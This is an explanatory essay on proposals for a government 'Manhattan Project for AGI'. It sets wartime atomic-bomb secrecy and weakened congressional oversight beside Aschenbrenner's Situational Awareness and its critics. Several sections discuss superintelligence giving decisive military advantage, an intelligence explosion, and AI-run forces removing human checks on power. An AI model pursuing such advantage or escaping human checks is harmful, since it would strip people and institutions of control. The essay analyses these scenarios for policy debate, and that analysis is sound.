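# National-Security Urgency and Calls for a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence

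## The wartime atomic bomb project and the comparison with AGI

A "Manhattan Project for AGI" is a proposal that the United States government lead or fund a national effort to build artificial general intelligence before China does. Writers, a congressional commission and federal officials have proposed versions of it since June 2024. The name comes from the programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who invoke it usually mean speed and a great deal of money, but the programme also depended on secrecy, and very few people were in a position to question it.

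Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. If AI systems took over the research that improves AI, progress might become very fast, and superintelligence might soon follow AGI. This possibility, called an intelligence explosion, is why the two ideas are usually discussed together. Researchers disagree about whether it would happen. The argument for urgency depends mostly on it, because a lead of a few months might then grow into one that no rival could close.

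A crash programme is a government effort that puts speed ahead of cost and normal procedure to reach one technical goal. For AGI, normal procedure consists of three kinds of norms, or expectations. Under safety norms, developers should test their systems before training them further or deploying them, and delay them if necessary. Under oversight norms, legislatures, courts, regulators and outside evaluators should be able to see and check what developers and agencies do. Under openness norms, researchers should be able to publish and move freely, and the public should know what they are building.

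Scholars still disagree about whether nuclear history offers useful lessons for AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy. But the wartime project is the best-documented case of what an American government gave up to win a technological race.

### From the 1939 letter to a crash programme

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt with the help of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States. Einstein said that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that he believed the German government was backing research on it. Roosevelt did not hear the case until 11 October, when his friend Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist, presented it. According to Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, the president worried about where the money would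 come from and was persuaded only over breakfast the next day.

The government's first response was much smaller and slower than a crash programme. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and the government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an online text of Gosling's history. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Early Government Support* (2014) notes that the committee and other officials still had no real sense of urgency.

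Secrecy began well before large-scale funding. In 1939, refugee physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing on fission, but American scientists at first declined. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the episode in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, with Szilard as its far-sighted hero. In 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush took charge of the government's uranium work, blocked further articles on the subject, and barred foreign-born scientists from membership of the committee, although foreign-born scientists had raised the alarm.

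British calculations sped up the project. Bush took them to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible but not to go beyond research and development. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December, the chemist James Conant told the scientists in charge that the policy was now an all-out effort. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's first public account of the project, records that Conant but added that only the military value of atomic bombs could justify such an effort. Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and authorised full-scale plants on 28 December. Earlier that month, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had achieved the first controlled chain reaction, so the physicists knew that the basic process worked by the time the government spent the largest sums.

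The chain of command was short. The Top Policy Group under Roosevelt consisted of Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. Bush also chaired a Military Policy Committee, which supervised General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers, who ran the project from September 1942. A district engineer under Groves managed the Manhattan Engineer District, from which the project takes its name. Groves kept centralising authority. When the War Department decided to decentralise domestic counterintelligence from January 1944, he moved the project's own unit under his command to keep control of it. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein counts fewer than a dozen people with any say over wartime policy on the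 bomb.

The Manhattan Project cost far more than originally estimated. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and a final cost of $2.2 billion by 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. At its peak, the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). That was a large share for one weapon, but the project was a small part of the war's total cost. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project at $20 billion and the whole American war effort at roughly $3.3 trillion, both in 1996 dollars.

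About 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project in June 1944, nearly one American in a thousand, and most of them did not know what it was for. By Wellerstein's figures, around 80% of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the uranium and plutonium, so most of the spending was on construction and industrial engineering. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received only 4%, although people mostly associate the project with the physicists there.

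### What urgency suspended

Congress lost control of the project's spending early. In December 1942 Bush warned Roosevelt that defending the project's budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The War Department therefore paid for the bomb with money that Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers and under the heading "Expediting Production". Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described the arrangement in a 1945 memorandum. When officials needed new appropriations, they mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session, and Marshall and Patterson (1945) both testified off the record.

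The Manhattan Project could hide its spending from Congress while the sums were modest, but for fiscal year 1945 it needed at least $600 million, too much to hide without help from members of Congress. On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed three House leaders, and in June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. All seven promised to support the project and keep it secret.

It is not entirely clear how much the leaders learned. The Congressional Research Service, relying partly on Groves, says they gave the project a "blank check" while knowing nothing about it. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, says Stimson reviewed the cost to date and Bush described how destructive the weapon was likely to be. The second account is probably more accurate, because it is much more detailed and quotes what Stimson and Bush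 wrote about the meetings. But even by that account, only seven of 531 members knew what Congress was paying for. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson said she went through the floor debates on the 1944 spending bill and found no real discussion of its contents.

Members of Congress who did ask questions were politely put off. Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee on waste in war production, grew curious in 1943 about a plant near Pasco, Washington, that was part of the Hanford works. On 17 June Stimson telephoned Truman and asked him to leave it alone (HISTORY.com editors, 2009, *FDR’s secretary of war stifles Truman’s inquiry into suspicious defense plant*). Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist reported that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in the state, and the Office of Censorship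 got the story withdrawn before it had spread far. Truman learned what the plant was for after he became president in April 1945.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, got somewhat further. In February 1945 he refused to approve the next year's funding without more information. Stimson and a fellow Republican persuaded him not to object on the House floor in exchange for a site visit. In May, Engel and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge under Groves's guidance and left satisfied. That was about as much legislative oversight as the project got, and it came about two months before the first bomb test.

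Groves enforced a rule he called compartmentalisation. The National Counterintelligence Center quotes him as saying that people were to learn whatever their own work required "and nothing else". The rule also covered members of Congress and the executive branch. Managers divided plant blueprints so that no one could work out the whole design from one part, and they gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false story about what the plant was making.

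Compartmentalisation seems to have slowed the work, though nobody knows by how much. Szilard told Congress after the war that without it the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, because scientists in separate compartments never put "two and two together". Groves thought it helped by keeping people's minds on the job. Neither man was neutral, and their claims cannot be tested. But Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, and Groves's own scientific adviser all worried at the time that scientists were exchanging too little information. James Franck, a physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but he still called the loss of talent and time a "stiff price".

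On 28 June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of elements that included uranium and ytterbium. Compliance was voluntary, but Army staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for mentions of these subjects.

In practice, the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of security and security ahead of oversight. Groves was sometimes willing to relax security when it got in the way of the bomb. In 1943, Army investigators suspected Oppenheimer of continuing ties to the Communist Party and recommended watching him closely or replacing him. Groves ordered his clearance "without delay" because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Groves later wrote that speed was paramount.

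The secrecy also failed to keep out the most important spies. Wellerstein writes that the system kept out Congress and the American public, "but not Joseph Stalin". Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed much of what he learned there to the Soviet Union, and project security learned of the espionage at the laboratory only after the war.

Urgency also overrode medical consent. From April 1945, doctors attached to the project injected plutonium into hospital patients to find out how much of it the body retains. The project needed this information to set safe exposure limits for the thousands of people who would be handling plutonium. The doctors began with Ebb Cade, a construction worker recovering from a car crash at Oak Ridge, and by 1947 they had injected eighteen people. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in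 1994, found almost no evidence that the doctors had told their patients what they were doing.

### After the German threat disappeared

The case for the American project rested on the belief that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. This was reasonable in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only months earlier and the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg was available to lead a German programme. But the United States had hardly any reliable intelligence on the subject until late in the war. According to the notes to the Atomic Archive's text of the official history, the German effort had foundered by the middle of 1942 and never got beyond the laboratory. The race had therefore in effect ended by the time Roosevelt approved the full-scale American plants in December of that year.

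Groves had sent the Alsos mission into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got with an atomic bomb. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. Security officers presented a thick dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a Soviet spy. They conceded that it was worthless after he refuted it, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

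In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says the reason he heard most often from the scientists who stayed was plain curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. The majority, in his view, were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. Rotblat wrote this recollection four decades later, and he had a motive to remember his colleagues as less scrupulous than himself. The argument about Japan also deserves more weight than he gives it, since people were still dying in large numbers in the Pacific war.

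Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. There is no independent record of the remark. In a television interview, Groves (1963) did say that almost from the start he had wanted to keep the project's secrets from Russia as well as from Germany and Japan, a weaker claim that lends some support to Rotblat's account. The project had begun as insurance against a German bomb, but by April 1945 its written rationale no longer depended on that threat. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, justified the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and then to keep the country safe by staying ahead in atomic weapons.

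Scientists at Chicago tried to reopen the question of using the bomb. In June 1945 a committee under Franck sent a report to the War Department. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly through secrecy, and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and wreck the chances of international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of observers from other countries. Four of Stimson's senior scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration that month but reported that they could think of none likely to end the war. Szilard then drafted a petition, signed by seventy of the Chicago scientists in July, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard had to send it through Army channels. It reached Stimson's office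 on 1 August, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

Some of the wartime secrecy then became permanent law. With the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and set up a joint congressional committee to watch over it. This restored real oversight, but Congress also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons or producing their fuel, no matter who had come up with it, until the commission chose to release it. The maximum penalty for passing such data on with intent to injure the United States was death. According to a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Marshall, by then secretary of defense, refused to tell even the committee's members how many nuclear weapons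 the country had and where they were when they asked.

### When AGI would be "a Manhattan Project away"

The bomb project succeeded partly because of when it began. If the United States had spent 40% of its national output on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. The example comes from Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, who asked how anyone could tell that AGI had reached the equivalent of 1942. (Their definition of AGI is slightly stricter than the usual one: at least human level in every cognitive domain.)

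Levin and Maas base their answer on a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem that needs one deep idea has a small surface area, so hiring thousands more researchers will not help much. The bomb had a large one by 1942, because different teams could separate isotopes, work the metals and shape the explosives. They call the stage at which the main theory is done, and mostly money and engineering are missing, the "runway". A state that recognised this stage could "sprint". The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took 0.4% of GDP at their peaks. For the United States in 2020, that share was about $80 billion a year, compared with an average of $475 million a year to build CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

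They saw three possibilities. The field might be approaching the runway, with basic discoveries still to come. It might already be on the runway, if making existing systems larger would be enough. Or there might never be a runway, because a single unpredictable insight would produce AGI without any large engineering effort. In 2020 they thought the first most likely, mainly because of how the best-informed people were behaving. Almost no leading lab claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and none had raised even a few billion dollars a year.

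That evidence has since reversed. By 2024 the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, were raising billions, and several of their leaders were publicly saying that AGI was a few years off. By the paper's test this is a sign of the runway, though a weaker one than it looks, since people raising money have reasons to say such things. The private funding also conflicts with Levin and Maas's assumption that only a few rich states could afford a sprint. If companies will pay for most of it anyway, it is less obvious what a government project would add.

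Levin and Maas proposed watching six signals:

- whether researchers can list the remaining sub-problems
- whether they know how performance grows with computing power, data and training time
- whether progress depends more on capital than on rare talent
- whether there are several approaches to try in parallel
- how quickly experiments give results
- how labs and governments behave

Levin and Maas wanted these measures to be public because they expected incentives to change abruptly. While AGI looks distant, a state loses little by cooperating. Once it looks reachable, each government may reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side", and start its own project at once, even if unsure the science is ready. The rush could compromise safety, and new rules on immigration, intellectual property and exports could disrupt open research. Levin and Maas were just as worried about the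 opposite mistake, in which democracies miss the signs and an authoritarian state sprints in secret.

A government can also be wrong about the runway. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what would now count as a search for AGI, decades too early. In 1942 Washington correctly judged that engineering could deliver a bomb, but misjudged how close Germany was to having one. Five of the six signals bear only on whether engineering can deliver the technology. Judging how close a rival is requires knowing what the rival is doing, and the United States had almost no information about the German program until American plants were already running.

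## Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay Situational Awareness, June 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that American companies were on course to build AGI by 2027 and that China could be close behind, mostly because the companies were easy to steal from. He therefore expected the United States government to be running the effort by 2027 or 2028, in a programme he called The Project.

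Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on a team that studied how people might control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking a document. He says the document was harmless and that his memo to the board about weak security was a major reason for the firing, which OpenAI denies. Two months later he published the 165-page essay. Its argument is a chain of forecasts, each dependent on the one before.

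### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for how well the training algorithm uses it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, effective compute has grown tenfold without any new chips. He estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year.

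Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner wrote that OpenAI's models advanced in that period from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five, a hundred-thousandfold increase. If ability rose by as much again, the models of 2027 would outperform experts with doctorates.

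Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude is somewhat generous, because his own trend rates give only four over four years. The fifth would require either exceptional progress on algorithms or a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, and he called a cluster of that size only plausible.

Aschenbrenner adds a further source of progress that he calls "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on tasks that require independent action. The raw model scored 5%. It scored 20% with the further training it had on release, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and supporting software. Aschenbrenner expected the largest gains from giving models more time to think. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he equates with a few minutes of human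 thought. A model that could reason for millions of tokens could work alone on a problem for months.

The product would be a "drop-in remote worker", which is roughly what Aschenbrenner means by AGI. It could do the entire job of an AI researcher or engineer, and practically any other job that people do at a computer. Robotics could come later, because his argument depends only on AI that can do AI research.

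Aschenbrenner acknowledged that labs were running out of text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out". Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, while a deduplicated copy of much of the public web holds about 30 trillion. Training on the same text repeatedly helps only up to a point. He expected labs to get past this "data wall" by having models practise on problems and learn from their own attempts, much as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman by playing against itself. He had no published result to support this, and based his view on the optimism of people inside the labs and on deep learning having overcome every earlier obstacle.

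Aschenbrenner also argued that rapid progress could not last. Companies can go from million-dollar to hundred-billion-dollar training runs only once, and he thought a trillion-dollar cluster was about the most anyone could afford. He expected progress to slow greatly after the early 2030s, so if scaling did not produce AGI within five to ten years, it might be a long way off. A government that launched a crash programme on this reasoning and did not reach AGI in that time would have an enormous project and no idea when it would end.

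### From AGI to a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner turns next to the intelligence explosion, starting with how many automated researchers a lab could run. He estimated that tens of millions of advanced chips would be available by 2027. Renting one cost about $1 an hour, and $1 bought around 33,000 tokens from a leading model, so the chips together could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He sets aside half of the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading lab in 2024.

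Aschenbrenner's argument requires only that a million times more effort make algorithmic progress ten times faster, and he does not claim a proportional speedup. A tenfold speedup would fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude, into one year. That would be enough to repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from AGI.

Aschenbrenner thinks the main obstacle is the supply of chips for experiments. Millions of automated researchers would have no more chips than human researchers would, and might spend most of their time waiting. His friend James Bradbury gave the version of this objection he found most compelling, which is that universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers but contribute little at the frontier, apparently because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on the wrong problems and lacked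 the labs' knowledge, while automated researchers would have read everything and would make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at labs agreed with him that a team could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten just by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. The rest of his argument depends on a factor of ten, which is the top of a range based on conversations and intuition.

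Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner answers with what he calls napkin math: algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff at a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold. If AI does the research, each round of progress would supply more than enough extra research effort to produce the next. But by his own trend, the computing power behind the largest models also grew about a hundredfold in those four years. Some of the progress may have come from bigger experiments rather than more researchers, and an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would lack that growth in computing power.

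Aschenbrenner also sketches a slower path, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, threefold a year later, and tenfold in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade.

He then argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage that rivals could not resist. Automated scientists could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. Better sensors would find nuclear submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. A lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance. If the intelligence explosion was fast, a lead of months might be enough, because a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

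The claim that a lead of months could be decisive is the least supported part of Aschenbrenner's essay. Drones and interceptors need factories, and he grants that robots might take a few extra years. Nearly all of the advantage from such a short lead would therefore have to come from capabilities that need little manufacturing. He suggests hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new bioweapons. One of these might work, but he gives no reason to think that any of them would reliably disarm a nuclear power.

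Aschenbrenner thought China could make adequate chips at two to three times the American cost and could build power plants much faster than the United States. The essay contains little evidence on whether China was really racing. He expected American labs to be years ahead in algorithms by default, a lead equivalent to having ten to a hundred times more computing power. But a thief could erase that lead by copying the algorithms or the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Federal prosecutors had just charged a Google employee with taking AI code, which, according to the indictment, he pasted into the notes application on his work laptop and saved as PDFs. Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0, on a scale where level 4 would give it some chance against the most capable states. Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI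 to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

In Aschenbrenner's account, China is a close rival largely because American labs are careless. This makes better security a more natural remedy than greater speed. He seems to agree, since he says locking down the labs may be the single most important thing to do.

### Which conclusions depend on which links

If labs had failed to get past the data wall, there would be no AGI this decade, and almost nothing else in the essay would follow. If AGI arrived but made research only two or three times faster, it would still matter enormously, but a rival a few months behind would probably stay a few months behind, and regulators would have some time to work. Aschenbrenner himself says that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, so his case for setting it aside depends on an intelligence explosion rather than on AGI itself.

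Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty because he thinks months could be decisive. He calls the hope for an international agreement on safety "fanciful", because either side could start a secret crash programme and win outright before the other reacted. If nuclear deterrence survived superintelligence, a side that cheated would gain much less, and an agreement would be easier to keep.

Aschenbrenner's case for the Project depends less on China than the essay's tone suggests. If Chinese labs were years behind and could not catch up through theft, the reason to hurry would mostly disappear. But he also argues that whoever controls superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he does not want that person to be the chief executive of a start-up. This argument supports public control of superintelligence even without a foreign rival, though it gives no reason to build superintelligence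 quickly.

Aschenbrenner attaches no probabilities to the links in his argument. If each of five links had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about one in three. That is compatible with his calling this the single most likely scenario, but hard to reconcile with his calling The Project "inevitable".

### What The Project would look like

The fullest description of a government AGI project is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, as published on the essay's website. Aschenbrenner expected people in Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027. A model might help a novice make a bioweapon, or investigators might find that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading labs. Officials would then start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

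The leading labs would then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). He compares this to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He does not expect outright nationalisation, though he does not rule it out. He thinks it more likely that the labs, the big cloud-computing companies and the government would form a joint venture, whose relationship with the Pentagon would resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the partners would build a trillion-dollar cluster in record time. Elsewhere in the essay he estimates that such a cluster would use more than 20% of American electricity production.

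Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would require a government project. A security expert told him that China could probably steal the model weights if it made this its top priority, even if private companies made an all-out effort to protect them. The expert said that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner also doubts that competing companies could slow down for safety, since each would fear that the others would carry on.

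Allies would join through something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. China would get a similar offer once it had clearly lost the race.

### Which norms would go and which would stay

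Situational Awareness argues that ordinary regulation would be abandoned during an intelligence explosion. The situation would change every week, and managing it would be more like fighting a war than pushing safety standards through a bureaucracy. Aschenbrenner imagines a commander whose tests of alignment (whether a system reliably pursues what its developers intend) gave ambiguous results. Delaying the next training run by three months would give more confidence, but the commander then learns from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner does not say what the commander should do.

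Aschenbrenner wants a large lead partly for safety, so that the United States can use some of it to slow down. With a two-year lead, the leaders of The Project could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their computing power from making systems more capable to alignment research, neither of which would be possible with a two-month lead. The weakness is that nothing would oblige them to use the lead this way, and the Manhattan Project did not slow down when it learned that there was no German bomb.

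Researchers would go through extreme vetting and regular integrity tests, live under constant monitoring, and work in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. They would know only what their own work required and would need approval from several people to run any code. They would also have "reduced freedom to leave", though it is unclear whether this means the building or the job. Companies could still publish models that lagged a couple of years behind, and private firms could develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the danger had passed.

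Aschenbrenner's historical evidence for secrecy is that in 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the measurement wrong, and with no American figure to check it against, the German project turned to heavy water instead. This shows that withholding one result from an enemy can matter a great deal, but not that researchers should keep secrets from each other, a practice Szilard himself blamed for slowing the American project. Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow the labs down, perhaps by 10%, but argues that this is better than letting China have everything.

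Aschenbrenner would also relax some norms unrelated to laboratories. To power the computing clusters, he wants exemptions from environmental review, faster federal permits and, if necessary, the use of natural gas despite technology companies' climate commitments.

Aschenbrenner wants more oversight than the Manhattan Project had. He notes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about it and says that "we probably shouldn't repeat that". Congress would have to approve the money, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Beyond that, he relies on the constitution, the courts and the readiness of generals to refuse illegal orders, all of which have long checked the government's power. He says the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed when first tested. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023;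 he returned within days.

The argument is reasonable, but another part of the essay undercuts it. In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would never have to fear a coup, because the machines would obey perfectly. The same would be true of an elected president. Generals can check a president by refusing orders only while the armed forces need generals. Courts can rule only on cases that someone brings, and few people inside a secret programme would be in a position to sue. Aschenbrenner concedes that almost no one had worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

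### "Not normative, but descriptive"

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim, that The Project is coming whether or not anyone likes it, as "not normative, but descriptive." It will be clear by the end of 2028 whether this forecast was right. But the same chapter of Situational Awareness also gives advice, saying that The Project is the only sane option and that it would be better for the government to start early. Elsewhere, Aschenbrenner writes that American labs have a duty to work with the military. A reader could accept the forecast without accepting any of this advice.

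The evidence for the forecast is mostly analogy. In March 2020 the country went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. In 1941 the government committed to developing the atomic bomb after two years of indecision. The government acted in both cases, but Aschenbrenner does not look at cases in which it ignored a warning or dealt with a dangerous technology without taking it over.

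Officials are among the essay's readers, so its forecast of what they will come to believe may also influence them. In a reply published within weeks, Gideon Futerman argued that the essay makes the world it describes more likely. His argument uses securitisation theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In their view, something becomes a security issue when somebody with authority declares it a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and the relevant audience accepts this. Measures that would normally be out of the question then become legitimate. The number of people it kills is not enough to make it a security issue. Futerman gives the example of a coal plant near a border. Nobody expects the neighbouring country to bomb the plant if its smoke kills ten people there a year, but that country might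 seriously consider bombing a launch site in the same place if a missile fired from it killed five.

Futerman's history comes from Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto examined ten attempts to get the great powers to treat something as a threat to all of humanity. The threats included nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. Sears found that the attempts failed when the great powers saw the issue as a matter of national survival instead. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. Neither side trusted the other enough to agree, the Soviet Union would not forgo the bomb while the Americans had it, and the arms race followed. The attempts did better on the ozone hole and, in part, on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation.

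By this standard, Futerman argued, Aschenbrenner had chosen the framing with the worse record. Once officials believe that national survival depends on being first, they will race even if nobody is racing against them, and they will find it very hard to stop and use their lead to work on safety. They may also provoke the war they fear. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, any nuclear power that saw it coming would have a motive to strike first. Aschenbrenner makes the same point, calling the initial incentives for first strikes "tremendous". Because AGI may be so expensive that only a state can pay for it, a national panic might also bring it forward by years.

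Sears's cases support this less firmly than Futerman suggests. Great powers that already distrust each other are more likely both to think in national terms and to fail at cooperation, so distrust could explain both the framing and the failure. The clearest success, on the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, also required governments to give up little of military value. If Aschenbrenner is right about what superintelligence can do, it is much more like the atomic bomb in this respect.

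The charge that the forecast is self-fulfilling is harder to answer, because a widely read American essay urging a race to superintelligence might convince China's leaders that AGI is important. Aschenbrenner thought they had probably not yet grasped this, and he called their failure to do so the "saving grace" of America's poor security.

Still, the essay has a good defence. Governments would eventually have stepped in even if Aschenbrenner had stayed silent, because the technology can be used in every weapon and computer network. It was therefore better to start arguing about Senate confirmation and the chain of command in 2024 than in the middle of an emergency. The alternative at the time was a handful of companies racing each other, with poor security and chief executives who answered to hardly anyone, rather than a cautious international effort. Aschenbrenner's sharpest point is that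 leaving superintelligence with those companies is the radical proposal.

This defence works well against leaving AGI development to the companies, but less well against a pause or a joint international project. Aschenbrenner says that rivals would cheat, and he cites failed arms-control agreements between the world wars, but he gives the subject only a paragraph and a long footnote, which is not much for an option that would make The Project unnecessary.

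### Technical objections, and how the forecasts stand in December 2026

None of this was urgent if AGI was decades away. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that the 2027 date rested on several leaps of faith. He wrote that the comparison with schoolchildren was misleading because models were better than teenagers at some things and hopeless at others. For example, models could invent court cases for a legal brief, which a teenager could be trusted not to do.

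More seriously, Kannegieter held that language models could not reason, but only matched patterns in their training data and broke down when a problem was new. A model that had learned "A is B" often could not work out that B is A. GPT-4 never exceeded 10% accuracy on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. On a set of abstract visual puzzles designed to test general reasoning, the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%. He doubted that unhobbling would help, since a model that could not tell good information from bad would still be unable to do so with a web browser.

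He also thought that Aschenbrenner offered little more than faith that the data problem would be solved. High-quality public text might run out by about 2028, copyright suits could take away some of the data labs already had, and much expert knowledge had never been written down. In 165 pages, Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucinations" once. These are plausible falsehoods that models produce, and an automated researcher that built each result on the last would soon be building on them.

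Most of these objections have not held up. As of December 2026, AI systems can clearly reason about problems whose answers are not in their training data. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new every year. Progress continued despite the shortage of text, and labs were able to put models to work without first eliminating hallucinations. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. Kannegieter cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own by 2060, and that date now looks much too late. He was right that the schoolchild scale is poor, since a system that can solve Olympiad problems but is uneven at other work does not match any school year.

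His worry about false urgency does not depend on the technical details. He wrote that leaders who believe a contest for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, and he gave the example of the domino theory that led the United States into Vietnam. Ten more years would allow time for safety research and building trust between governments. He also noted that Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in excitement about AI, because he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss occurred in July 2026.

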